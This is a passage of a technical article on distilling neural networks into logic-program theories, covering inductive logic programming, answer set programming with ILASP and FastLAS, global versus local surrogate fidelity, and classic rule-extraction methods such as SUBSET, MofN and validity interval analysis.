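# Distilling neural networks into logic-program theories: global and local approximation and what each can explain

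## Neural networks, logic programs and learning programs from examples

Distilling a neural network into a logic-program theory means building a small set of logical rules whose outputs match those of a trained network, without changing the network itself. The rules are a surrogate, a readable model fitted to another model's outputs to explain it. A theory here is any finite set of logical rules or constraints that yields an output for each input. A global theory approximates the network across all the inputs on which people use it, while a local theory approximates it only near one input whose output needs explaining. Methods for building these theories range from the rule extraction of the 1990s to inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that produces logic programs from examples.

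### A trained network as a function

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers by which it scales its inputs, until its outputs fit a set of training data. The weights then stay fixed, and the network is a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x). Anyone with access can call f on any input of the right form, including inputs outside the training data. Some methods need only this access. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, treat the network as an oracle. They call it on sampled inputs and learn rules from its outputs.

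A neural network's weights can be inspected too, but they are not readable as reasons for its output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe the product of such learning as "a table of numbers" that weight the features, or hidden features where the network has several layers. A weight in a later layer scales a hidden feature, which is a mixture of the inputs that has no name, and the weight's effect on the output depends on what the other units are computing. The networks that Fossemò and colleagues trained on recipe preferences are tiny by current standards, but with 34 inputs and three layers of 64 units, each has more than ten thousand weights.

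The difficulty does not vanish when every weight belongs to a named input. Consider a network with a single unit and four binary inputs a, b, c and d, which outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3 and 0 otherwise. Call it the four-input network. It has sixteen possible inputs:

| a b c d | Sum | Output | a b c d | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
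| 0 0 1 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 1 |

Eight of the sixteen outputs are 1. The weight on a is 1.5 times the weight on b, but the table shows a wider gap in their effects. With the other three inputs fixed, switching a from 0 to 1 changes the output in six of the eight cases, while switching b changes it in two. Whether switching either input changes the output in a given case depends on the other three. A person can check all this by hand with sixteen rows, but not with 34 real-valued inputs.

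### Facts, rules and "not"

A logic program consists of statements about atoms. An atom is a predicate applied to some terms, such as `enjoys_lego(alice)`, and it is either true or false. A fact asserts one atom outright. A rule has a head and a body, with the sign `:-` between them standing for "if" and the commas in the body for "and". The following program adapts an example from Cropper and Dumančić:

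```
builder(alice).      builder(bob).
enjoys_lego(alice).  enjoys_lego(claire).
happy(X) :- builder(X), enjoys_lego(X).
```

In the program, words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so the rule applies to everyone. Both conditions hold for Alice, so the program derives that she is happy. Bob fails one condition and Claire fails the other, so it cannot derive that either of them is happy, and under the usual convention whatever a program cannot derive counts as false.

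A definite clause is a rule with exactly one atom in its head and no negation in its body. Horn clauses, the fragment of logic on which Prolog is based, include definite clauses and also allow an empty head. The rule `:- smaller, greater.`, which has an empty head, is a constraint that forbids the two atoms from being true together.

Definite clauses are monotonic, meaning that a further clause can add conclusions but never take one away. That makes exceptions awkward to express. Negation as failure supplies them. The expression `not p` holds when the program offers no way to derive `p`, as in this pair of lines:

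```
sunny.
happy :- sunny, not weekday.
```

Here `happy` follows because nothing derives `weekday`. If the fact `weekday.` is added, `happy` no longer follows. This "not" is weaker than a proof of falsity. D'Asaro (2026) points out in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* that `not penguin(X)` means only that the program fails to show that X is a penguin.

The convention is handy for a network with binary inputs. Each input that equals 1 is written as a fact and the others are left out, so the input 1010 becomes `a. c.` and `not d` holds exactly when d is 0. A theory outputs 1 on that input if, together with those facts, it derives an agreed atom such as `out`.

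### Answer sets

Once rules may contain "not", a program can fit several states of affairs, or none. Take a single coin:

```
heads :- not tails.
tails :- not heads.
```

In answer set programming (ASP), the answer sets of such a program define its meaning. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. To test whether a set of atoms is an answer set, one assumes that only those atoms are true and keeps only the rules whose bodies are then true. The set is an answer set if it satisfies the remaining rules and no proper subset of it does.

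If we guess that only `heads` is true, the rule for `tails` drops out because its body requires `heads` to be false. The rule for `heads` remains, and the guess satisfies it but the empty set does not, so {heads} is an answer set. By the same argument, so is {tails}. If we guess that both atoms are true, both rules drop out, and the guess is too large because the empty set satisfies everything that is left. If we guess that neither is true, both rules remain and the guess violates them. The program therefore has exactly two answer sets. The same test shows that the one-line program `p :- not p.` has none.

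Requiring that no smaller part suffice excludes atoms that no rule supports. Programs with only definite clauses always have a single answer set, and for them the definition adds nothing to the plain reading of "if".

### Weak constraints

An ordinary constraint discards answer sets. A weak constraint leaves them all in place and attaches a cost to some, which turns a collection of possible solutions into a ranking. A puzzle of D'Asaro's shows the mechanism. A farmer wants as many animals as possible but would rather they did not eat one another:

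```
animal(fish).    animal(cat).    animal(dog).
eats(cat,fish).  eats(dog,cat).
0 { keep(X) } 1 :- animal(X).
:~ keep(X), keep(Y), eats(X,Y). [1@2, X, Y]
:~ keep(X). [-1@1, X]
```

The line with braces is a choice rule, under which the farmer may or may not keep each animal. That gives eight answer sets, one for each selection of animals. The lines beginning with `:~` are weak constraints. In the square brackets, the number before the @ is a weight and the number after it is a priority level. Every predator kept together with its prey adds a penalty of 1 at level 2, and every animal kept adds a penalty of −1, in effect a reward, at level 1.

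Keeping all three animals costs 2 at level 2 and −3 at level 1. Keeping only the fish and the dog costs 0 at level 2 and −2 at level 1. The solver compares costs at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties, so keeping the fish and the dog is the better option, even though it means fewer animals. If the two levels were swapped, the farmer would keep all three. Formally, one answer set is better than another if its total is smaller at some level and their totals are equal at every higher level. Anyone reading a learned theory of this kind therefore needs to know whether higher or lower levels take priority.

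An example in Fossemò and colleagues is inconsistent about the order in which priority levels are compared. Three atoms q(a), q(b) and q(c) may each be true or false. The atoms q(a) and q(c) have weights 1 and −1 at level 2, and q(b) has weight 3 at level 1. The text first describes the ranking as minimising level 1 and then level 2, but a few lines later gives the standard rule, under which the highest level with a difference decides. Both orders make q(c) alone the best choice, which is probably why the slip is easy to miss, but they rank some other choices differently. Choosing q(b) and q(c) gives a total weight of −1 at level 2 and 3 at level 1, while choosing nothing gives 0 at both. The standard semantics therefore ranks the pair above the empty choice, and the reversed order ranks it below.

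The terms after the level determine what the solver counts separately. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) illustrates this with a timetable in which `assign(D,S)` puts an interview in slot S on day D. With the bracket `[1@1]`, any timetable with at least one interview has a penalty of 1. With `[1@1, D]`, the penalty is the number of days with interviews, and with `[1@1, D, S]`, it is the number of interviews.

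Weak constraints also give a theory a natural way to express a preference. The theory prefers whichever of two items has the lower total penalty, and equal totals mean a tie. These three outcomes match the three possible answers of the networks Fossemò and colleagues set out to explain, which are trained to compare pairs of items.

### Learning a program from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the search for a logic program that accounts for given examples. A learning task has three inputs. The first is background knowledge, a program that holds from the start. The second is the language bias, or space of allowed rules, which fixes which predicates may appear in the head and the body of a learned rule and how many variables the rule may use. The third is a set of examples that describe what should and should not follow.

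In the Lego example, the background knowledge gives four people's jobs and which of them enjoy Lego. Alice is a positive example of a happy person, and Bob, Claire and Dave are negative examples. The rule "builders are happy" fails because it also covers Bob, and "estate agents are happy" fails because it doesn't cover Alice. The rule "builders who enjoy Lego are happy" covers Alice and none of the others, so an ILP system may return it.

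A system can only return rules from the space of allowed rules, however well a rule outside it would fit. This space also grows fast. D'Asaro declares one possible head (`flies`), two possible body predicates (`winged` and `penguin`) and one variable, which already yield ten candidate rules.

### What ILASP adds

ILASP, short for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs, is the ILP system that Fossemò and colleagues use. It learns choice rules, constraints and weak constraints as well as ordinary rules, and its examples are correspondingly richer. Each one can list atoms that must hold, atoms that must not, and a context, a small program that applies to that example alone. Two rows of the four-input network's table look like this:

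```
#pos(row1010, {out}, {}, {a. c.}).
#pos(row1001, {}, {out}, {a. d.}).
```

Both are labelled `#pos`, although the network outputs 0 on the second. In ILASP, a positive example requires at least one answer set that contains all the required atoms and none of the excluded ones, while a negative example requires that no such answer set exist.

A learner cannot infer a preference from examples of this sort. A weak constraint never changes which answer sets exist, so removing it from a program leaves a shorter program that covers the same examples. Law and colleagues therefore introduced ordering examples, in which one partial answer set ranks above another. A brave ordering must hold for at least one pair of matching answer sets, and a cautious ordering must hold for every such pair. The two are equivalent when each item has only one answer set.

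Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, give the case of a traveller who chooses between journeys made up of several legs. From a set of such choices ILASP learned three weak constraints. With shorter predicate names they are:

```
:~ walk(L), crime(L,C), C > 3. [1@3, L, C]
:~ bus(L). [1@2, L]
:~ walk(L), distance(L,D). [D@1, L, D]
```

The traveller wants first to avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 3, then to take few buses, and then to walk a short distance. In the last line the weight is a variable, so the penalty grows with the distance. One ordering example ranked journey A above journey B. Both include one bus ride, but A has a walk of 500 through an area rated 2, and B has a walk of 1,000 through an area rated 5. Level 3, which is compared first, already favours A, because A's penalty there is 0 and B's is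 1. Another example declared journeys C and D equally good. Each consists of two bus rides, so their penalties are equal at every level.

To explain a network, one uses its outputs as examples in place of the traveller's preferences. Fossemò and colleagues run their network on a pair of recipes and turn the output into a brave ordering, where `<` means the first recipe is preferred, `=` means uncertainty and `>` means the second is preferred. The sign `<` is used for the first recipe because the preferred recipe has the lower penalty.

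ILASP returns a shortest program that covers the examples, counted in literals (atoms with or without "not"). Minimising length also makes it generalise. Given one toss of three coins, it returns three facts that list the outcome. Given a second toss with a different outcome as well, it returns a pair of general rules by which every coin lands on heads or tails, because this is the shortest program that covers both tosses.

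Insisting on every example can be a mistake, so ILASP lets each one carry a penalty, a price for leaving it uncovered. The system then minimises

|H| + the sum of the penalties of the uncovered examples,

where |H| is the length of the program H. An example with an infinite penalty must be covered. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) contains about the smallest case possible. The rule `a :- b.` covers everything at a length of 2, for a score of 2. If the one example that needs the rule has a penalty of 1, the empty program scores 1 and wins.

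A trained network does not mislabel its own outputs, but the formula still matters for surrogates because it determines how much a longer program must improve agreement with the network to be preferred. At a penalty of 1 per example, adding a rule with two literals improves the score only if it reduces the number of uncovered examples by more than two; a reduction of exactly two leaves the score unchanged. This trade-off can be skewed by accident when one kind of example is far more common. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) warns that the learned program is then likely to treat all of the rarer kind as noise, and recommends higher penalties for the rarer kind.

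Penalties can greatly change the theory a system learns. D'Asaro ran FastLAS, a system related to ILASP, on logs of granted and denied access requests. With every example compulsory, it returned about 55 rules, some of which applied only to a single user or resource. With a penalty of 1 on each example, it returned about nine, such as "employees may act" and "managers handle budgets". The shorter theory also did better on held-out requests, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974 against 0.929. A shorter theory will not do better on all data, but in this case the 46 or so extra rules mostly covered outliers.

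### How Aleph and FastLAS differ

Earlier work on explaining black-box models with ILP used Aleph, an older system written in Prolog. Aleph learns one clause at a time. It picks a positive example and builds the most specific clause that entails that example, known as the bottom clause. For a red square, the bottom clause has the conditions red, square, rectangle and polygon. Aleph then searches among more general versions of this clause. By default, it scores each version by the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative examples covered. It adds the best clause to the program, sets aside the positive examples now covered, and starts again.

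The bottom clause keeps the search small because the learner never considers a condition such as "blue" for a red square. However, choosing clauses one at a time may not produce the shortest program. The loop also assumes that examples stay covered once a clause covers them. Law and colleagues explain that this assumption fails in a non-monotonic setting, where a new rule can undo the coverage of an earlier example. From ILASP2i onwards, ILASP also works through examples step by step, but it learns a complete new program at each step and keeps checking the full set of examples.

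ILASP's weakness is that the versions Law and colleagues describe list every allowed rule before the search begins. FastLAS instead uses the examples to build a much smaller set of candidate rules that is still guaranteed to contain a best solution. Given one example and the declarations that produce ten candidates in ILASP, FastLAS kept one. It can handle tens of thousands of examples and lets the user define what "best" means, whereas ILASP uses a fixed measure.

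In exchange, FastLAS supports only part of the language. The version that D'Asaro documents, 2.2.0, does not learn weak constraints, choice rules or recursive definitions, and it does not accept ordering examples. These limits are tolerable for a network that sorts inputs into classes, but for one that ranks items, the user has to recast the task. D'Asaro does this with a small invented sushi dataset, asking which items a person likes instead of which of two items the person prefers. FastLAS returns a rule for seafood with an oiliness of at least 3, which separates liked from disliked items but cannot rank two liked ones. Fossemò and colleagues want the ranking, so they accept ILASP's longer running times.

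## What global and local approximation mean

ILASP returns some theory for almost any sample of a network's outputs. Whether the theory explains the network depends on where the two are meant to agree, how closely they must agree there, and how large the theory may be. Fossemò and colleagues define these requirements formally.

### The 2026 definitions

Let f : X → Y be the trained network and 𝒯 a class of candidate theories that take the same inputs. For a region A within X, the error L(T, f, A) measures how badly a theory T reproduces f on A. The complexity Ω(T) measures the size of T, such as its number of rules. A theory is acceptable on A if its error is within a tolerance ε and its complexity is within a size limit κ.

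- T is an **approximation** of f on A if L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε, where the infimum runs over every T′ in 𝒯. In other words, no theory in the class beats T by more than ε.
- T is an **explanation** of f on A if it is an approximation and Ω(T) ≤ κ.
- A **global explanation** is an explanation on X_rel, the part of X that matters for the task, such as the inputs on which people intend to use the network.
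- A **local explanation** at a query x\* is an explanation on the ball B_r(x\*), which contains every input within distance r of x\* under some metric d.

Global and local explanations differ only in the choice of A, so the same learner and the same rule language can serve for both.

### The LIME objective

These definitions generalise LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions. For a query x, LIME returns the model g in a class G of simple models that minimises

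L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where π_x(z) is the nearness of a sample z to the query. In the version they tested, G contains linear models, and the two ingredients of the error are

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)  and  L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

D is a distance, σ is a width and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of zeros and ones showing which words of a text are present. LIME deletes random parts of the query, runs the network on each altered version and fits g to the outputs. A sample at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37 and one at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02, so errors far from the query have little effect on the fit.

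Fossemò and colleagues define the neighbourhood of a query as a ball, which has a sharp edge, but in practice their method is closer to LIME, whose weights fade gradually with distance. They generate neighbours by adding Gaussian noise, which has no outer limit, and they vary the penalties on ILASP's examples to give priority to nearby pairs of recipes. However, the formula in their main text sets each penalty equal to the pair's distance from the query. Taken literally, this gives priority to distant pairs, because leaving them uncovered incurs the largest penalties. A penalty that falls with distance, as LIME's weights do, would give nearby pairs the intended priority.

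### Fidelity needs a distribution

When the outputs are classes, the natural error is the share of inputs on which theory and network disagree. Fidelity is the share on which they agree:

fidelity(T, f, D) = P(T(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from the distribution D.

Accuracy is defined the same way, with the true label in place of f(x). The recipe networks are right on about 83% of held-out pairs, so a theory that copied them perfectly would have 100% fidelity and about 83% accuracy on those pairs.

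Fidelity is undefined without D. For example, the four-input network outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3, and the one-rule theory `out :- a.` outputs 1 exactly when a is 1. They disagree on two inputs, 0110 and 1001.

| Inputs, all equally likely | Fidelity of `out :- a.` |
|---|---|
| All sixteen | 87.5% |
| The eight with b ≠ c | 100% |
| The eight with b = c | 75% |
| The six with exactly two 1s | 67% |
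| Only 0110 and 1001 | 0% |

Fidelity also depends on how often each input occurs, so naming the set of inputs is not enough. If 1001 makes up half of the inputs in use, the fidelity cannot exceed 50%. The notation L(T, f, A) does not include these frequencies, since A is only a set.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) defines local approximation as minimising the expected loss over an explicit distribution of perturbations around the query. It shows that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, differ only in that distribution and in the loss. It also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G achieves over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its loss reaches at least d(f, G), because every model in G has an input with a loss at least that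 large, and one can always draw a neighbourhood that includes it. The theorem therefore rules out calling an explanation the best without naming a neighbourhood. It does not show that an explanation fails where anyone uses it, since the bad input may be remote or rare.

The distribution also determines how to interpret the local results of Fossemò and colleagues. They learn a separate theory for each query from perturbed pairs, then test it only on that query. Their local fidelity is therefore the share of queries that these theories get right, rather than agreement across the balls in the definition.

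A theory can meet the definition of a local explanation, even with ε = 0, and still give the wrong output for the input it is meant to explain. For example, the four-input network outputs 0 on the query 1001. If the distance between two inputs is the number of places in which they differ, the ball of radius 1 around 1001 contains five inputs. Among theories with at most one rule and one condition, `out :- a.` is the best on this ball. It agrees with the network on four inputs, while any other such theory agrees on at most three. Its only error is on 1001. Anyone who wants to explain a particular output should therefore add the requirement T(x\*) = f(x\*).

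Good global fidelity does not guarantee good local fidelity either. Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this holds only if the global fidelity is perfect. If a theory has an error rate of e over a whole region, its error rate can be as high as e/p in a part of the region that has probability p. A theory with 99% global fidelity may therefore disagree with the network throughout a neighbourhood that holds 1% of the inputs.

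### The best theory in a class may be poor

The definition of an approximation compares T only with other theories in 𝒯. If the language bias allows rules for the four-input network to mention only d, the best theory is `out :- not d.`, which agrees with the network on ten of the sixteen inputs, compared with eight for always answering 1. It still counts as an approximation with ε = 0, and because it has only one rule, it also counts as an explanation under any reasonable size limit.

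A theory that qualifies as an explanation may no longer qualify when the class 𝒯 is enlarged. Among theories with at most one rule and one condition, `out :- a.` is the best over all sixteen inputs and qualifies with ε = 0. If 𝒯 contains every program whose rules list the inputs with or without "not", some theory in it matches the network on every input, so the lowest error is zero and `out :- a.` qualifies only if ε is at least 1/8. If ε is smaller and explanations are limited to one rule, no explanation exists.

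Fossemò and colleagues also describe an explanation informally as a simple model with high fidelity, which is stricter than their formal condition. Setting a maximum value for L would make the formal condition require high fidelity too. Ribeiro and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that a network may be so non-linear, even near the query, that no linear model is faithful to it. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and showing the user that estimate.

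The definitions also assume that the theory and the network take the same inputs. In the recipe experiments, the networks use 36 classes of ingredients and ILASP uses 12 broader ones, so a theory may be unable to distinguish two recipes that the network can. Han and colleagues object to LIME on similar grounds, arguing that fitting a model with binary inputs to a network with continuous inputs is not true function approximation.

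### Choices that the network does not settle

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe global surrogates as covering "the entire feature space". For recipes, that space includes combinations of ingredients that nobody would cook. Someone has to decide which inputs count, and that decision can determine whether a theory is good. If b and c stand for two options on a form, exactly one of which must be ticked, then b and c always differ and `out :- a.` is a perfect global theory. If a later version of the form requires ticking both or neither, the theory's fidelity falls to 75% (with all permitted inputs equally likely), although neither the network nor the theory has changed. Vidal and Ferry cite recent methods for shrinking ensembles of decision trees in which this choice is explicit. One guarantees unchanged outputs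 only for plausible inputs, defined as those in a region set to contain a chosen fraction of the data. Another limits the guarantee further, to plausible inputs on which the original ensemble is confident.

A local theory also requires choosing a radius around the query. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to separate two half-moons of points. They then fitted logistic regressions to its outputs on 2,000 points from discs of various radii around one query. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the largest disc and negative in the smaller ones, so the explanations of the same query gave that feature opposite effects on the output. Fidelity improved as the disc shrank and then levelled off.

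Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how much the neighbourhood's width affects LIME's error. On a wine dataset with 13 features, they compared LIME's linear models with a neural network's predicted probabilities. The root-mean-square error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.262 at a width of 1 and 0.499 at LIME's default of ¾√n, or about 2.7 for n = 13. They consider the default too wide to count as local. But they measured each error within its own neighbourhood, so the figures do not show that the narrowest width is best. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) points out that in the extreme case, the neighbourhood is the query alone and a model with no error is trivial to find. Such a model cannot be used to tell what would happen if the input changed.

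Measuring a radius requires a distance metric, and categorical features have no natural one. Fossemò and colleagues define the distance between two pairs of recipes as the sum of the distances between corresponding recipes. Between two recipes, they use Euclidean distance for continuous features and count any difference in a categorical feature as 3. They call this value arbitrary and chose it because ILASP needs integer weights and 3 suits the range of their continuous features. No categorical feature changes in a ball with a radius below 3, so the examples can show whether it matters that a dish is a starter or a main course only when the radius is at least 3.

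Some methods derive nearness from the data instead. MAPLE, discussed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), uses the structure of a tree ensemble to weight the training points, so the neighbourhood depends on patterns that help prediction. This replaces one modelling assumption with another, and no neutral metric exists for checking either.

### Between global and local

LIME's width parameter, σ, controls how local the approximation is. As σ grows, every weight approaches 1, and the local objective becomes a global one over the sampling distribution. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) also uses σ to vary locality, but in the opposite direction. At zero, the neighbourhood covers all inputs equally, and larger values narrow it. Its explanations generally became more accurate as they became more local, except on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, where the model seemed to have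 little local structure to capture.

A region can also be something other than a ball or the whole space. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the input space into non-overlapping regions, for example with a decision tree, and explains the model separately in each. *REALM* (2026) applies the idea to surrogates of neural networks, using one simple model per region, on the grounds that a single global surrogate often performs poorly. The definition of an explanation still applies, with each region or subgroup as its own A.

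In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) use an example to show why such regions can be better than balls. A model computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when it is positive. An explanation based on a neighbourhood that straddles x₆ = 0 mixes the two formulas, so it may attribute influence to x₃ even for an input with negative x₆, where the output doesn't depend on x₃. Amoukou and Brunel instead group inputs for which the same features matter and explain each group as a whole. Two members of a group may lie far apart, so a ball around one might miss the other.

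A rule can also define its own region, because its body states where it applies. For the four-input network, the rule `out :- a, not d.` covers four of the sixteen inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all four. Anchors, which are single rules chosen to hold with high probability, define their regions this way, as do the leaves of a decision tree. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's answer on inputs that reach it. A learner that chooses its own region can raise fidelity by selecting one with easy inputs, so the fidelity of such a rule needs to be reported with its coverage. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a third quantity, in addition to fidelity and complexity, and prefer the theory with greater coverage when the other two are equal.

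### An older meaning of "local" and "global"

Some older literature on rule extraction uses "global" and "local" differently. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists an earlier survey that calls pedagogical methods global and decompositional methods local. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, while decompositional methods derive rules for individual units. The tutorial notes *Understanding the data* likewise call validity interval analysis, a technique from 1995, a "global method" because its rules lead directly from inputs to outputs.

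Under that usage LIME would be global, since it treats the network as a single function from inputs to outputs. A rule for one hidden unit would be local even if it held for every possible input. El Mekkaoui and colleagues themselves use the words in the current sense, where a global explanation describes the network's behaviour as a whole and a local one explains its decision on a particular input.

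## Extracting rules from the weights of a network

A decompositional method turns each unit of a network into rules about the units that feed it, then connects these rules from the inputs to the output. Writing a unit's rules is simplest if units have only two states. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that every unit in a trained network is close to either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Each link then carries its full weight or nothing, and a unit switches on when the weights of its active links add up to more than its threshold.

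### Subset search

Subset search looks for combinations of inputs that turn on a unit regardless of the other inputs. The signs of the weights narrow the search. An input with a positive weight can only help turn the unit on, so no rule needs its negation, and an input with a negative weight can appear only after "not". With four inputs, this leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rule bodies instead of 3⁴ = 81.

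Towell and Shavlik's version, SUBSET, first collects sets of positively weighted inputs that are enough to switch the unit on. It then checks whether the negatively weighted inputs could switch the unit off again. In the four-input network, which outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3, five sets of positive inputs are enough:

| Active inputs | Sum | Sum if d is also 1 | Rule body |
|---|---|---|---|
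| a | 3 | 1 | a, not d |
| b, c | 4 | 2 | b, c, not d |
| a, b | 5 | 3 | a, b |
| a, c | 5 | 3 | a, c |
| a, b, c | 7 | 5 | a, b, c |

The last body is redundant, because `a, b` already covers every input that it covers. Four rules remain:

```
out :- a, not d.
out :- a, b.
out :- a, c.
out :- b, c, not d.
```

The four rules derive `out` on exactly the eight inputs for which the network outputs 1. The input 1001, which the one-rule theory `out :- a.` gets wrong, satisfies none of their bodies.

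The time this search takes grows exponentially with the number of links. A unit with n links has 2ⁿ subsets, so a unit with 34 inputs, as in the first layer of the recipe networks, has about 17 billion. A more efficient search does not always help, because the resulting set of rules can be very large. If a unit has 20 links of weight 1 and switches on when at least ten are active, it needs a separate rule for each choice of ten inputs, 184,756 in all.

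Practical versions therefore limit the search, which makes them inexact. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule in 1988 but still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. SUBSET instead limits the number of subsets it collects for each unit.

### M-of-N rules

The unit with 20 equal links needs only one rule if the rule can count: `out` holds if at least 10 of the 20 inputs are 1. Towell and Shavlik's main method, MofN, looks for rules of this form, "at least M of these N conditions". It has six steps:

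1. Group each unit's incoming links into clusters with similar weights.
2. Give every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight.
3. Delete clusters that make no difference to whether the unit switches on.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weighted count with a few M-of-N rules.

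The third step uses two checks. One calculates whether a cluster could ever change the unit's state. The other sets the cluster's input to zero on each training example and keeps the cluster only if the unit's state changes at least once. In Towell and Shavlik's illustration, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. The four weak links together add at most 4.4, which never changes whether the unit reaches its threshold, so the step removes them and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

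The four-input network also has a shorter form of this kind. A weight of −2 on d has the same effect as a weight of 2 on "not d" with the threshold raised from 3 to 5. The conditions b, c and "not d" are then interchangeable, so two rules replace the four: `out` holds if a is 1 and at least one of the three conditions holds, or if all three hold.

Trained weights rarely form such neat groups, and averaging them can change what a unit does. Alexander and Mozer suggest measuring the error between the real weights w and the nearest set of M-of-N weights t as ‖t − w‖²/‖w‖². A small error does not guarantee high fidelity. For the weights 3, 2, 2 and −2, the nearest weights of equal magnitude are 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 and −2.25, an error of only 3.6%. Yet with the threshold still at 3, the altered unit gives the wrong output on three of the sixteen inputs.

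Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, in 106 sequences. The other was to find splice junctions, where cells cut out superfluous DNA, in 1,000 sequences. They built the networks with KBANN, a program that translates a rough set of textbook rules into units and links before training, so many hidden units started out with a name and a meaning.

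| | Promoters: SUBSET | Promoters: MofN | Splice junctions: SUBSET | Splice junctions: MofN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on training examples | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| Fidelity where the network is wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

For promoters, SUBSET produced 322 rules, while MofN extracted nine from a network with about 3,000 links trained on all the promoter data. Several of those nine contain weighted counts, and Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky". On new promoter sequences, MofN's rules were statistically indistinguishable from the network in accuracy and more accurate than three methods that learn or revise rules without a network.

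The second row of the table shows that MofN's rules rarely reproduce the network's mistakes. On splice junctions the rules were more accurate than the network on test data, which Towell and Shavlik attribute to less overfitting. They saw the same pattern on the MONKS problems, artificial tasks with 432 possible cases. In all but one of the settings they plotted, the extracted rules classified every case correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed. This is useful to someone who wants good rules, but it makes the rules a worse explanation of the network, because they are right in places where the network is wrong.

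### Proving rules with intervals

Many networks violate the assumption that units are either on or off. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) describes validity interval analysis, which does not need this assumption. The method assigns each unit an interval that must contain its activation, then narrows these intervals by working forward and backward through the network. Going forward, it computes the smallest and largest sums that a unit can receive from the previous layer. Going backward, it computes which activations in the previous layer are compatible with the intervals in the next one. Both steps are linear programming problems because the method first converts each unit's activation interval into an interval for its weighted sum.

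The method proves by contradiction that every input in a certain box belongs to class C. It restricts the inputs to the box and the output to values outside C, then narrows the intervals. If the intervals become contradictory, the rule holds for the entire box, which may contain infinitely many inputs.

Suppose the inputs of the four-input network can take any value from 0 to 1. If a = 1 and d = 0, the sum is at least 3 whatever b and c are. Assuming that the sum is below 3 therefore leads to a contradiction, which proves `out :- a, not d.` for all b and c in that range. If only a = 1 is fixed, the sum can fall to 1, so the same assumption leads to no contradiction and `out :- a.` remains unproved.

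To find rules worth proving, Thrun starts from a single input and widens the box around it for as long as the proof succeeds. The test case was a network with five hidden units that computes the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The rules separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule declares a position safe if the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less. It covers 17.1% of all positions by volume, but most rules cover far less:

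| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun's text gives eleven rules that cover more than half of the space, which does not match these figures. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space on either side of it. Keeping the rules exact where they apply therefore leaves some inputs without an answer.

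A rule can be correct even if the analysis fails to prove it, because treating each layer of weights separately can make the intervals wider than necessary.

### Networks that compute logic programs

KBANN's networks start as rules but drift away from them in training. Another line of research begins with an exact match between a program and a network. It uses the immediate consequence operator T_P of a program P, which takes a set I of true atoms and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies are true in I:

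T_P(I) = {q : P contains a rule q :- B, and B is true in I}.

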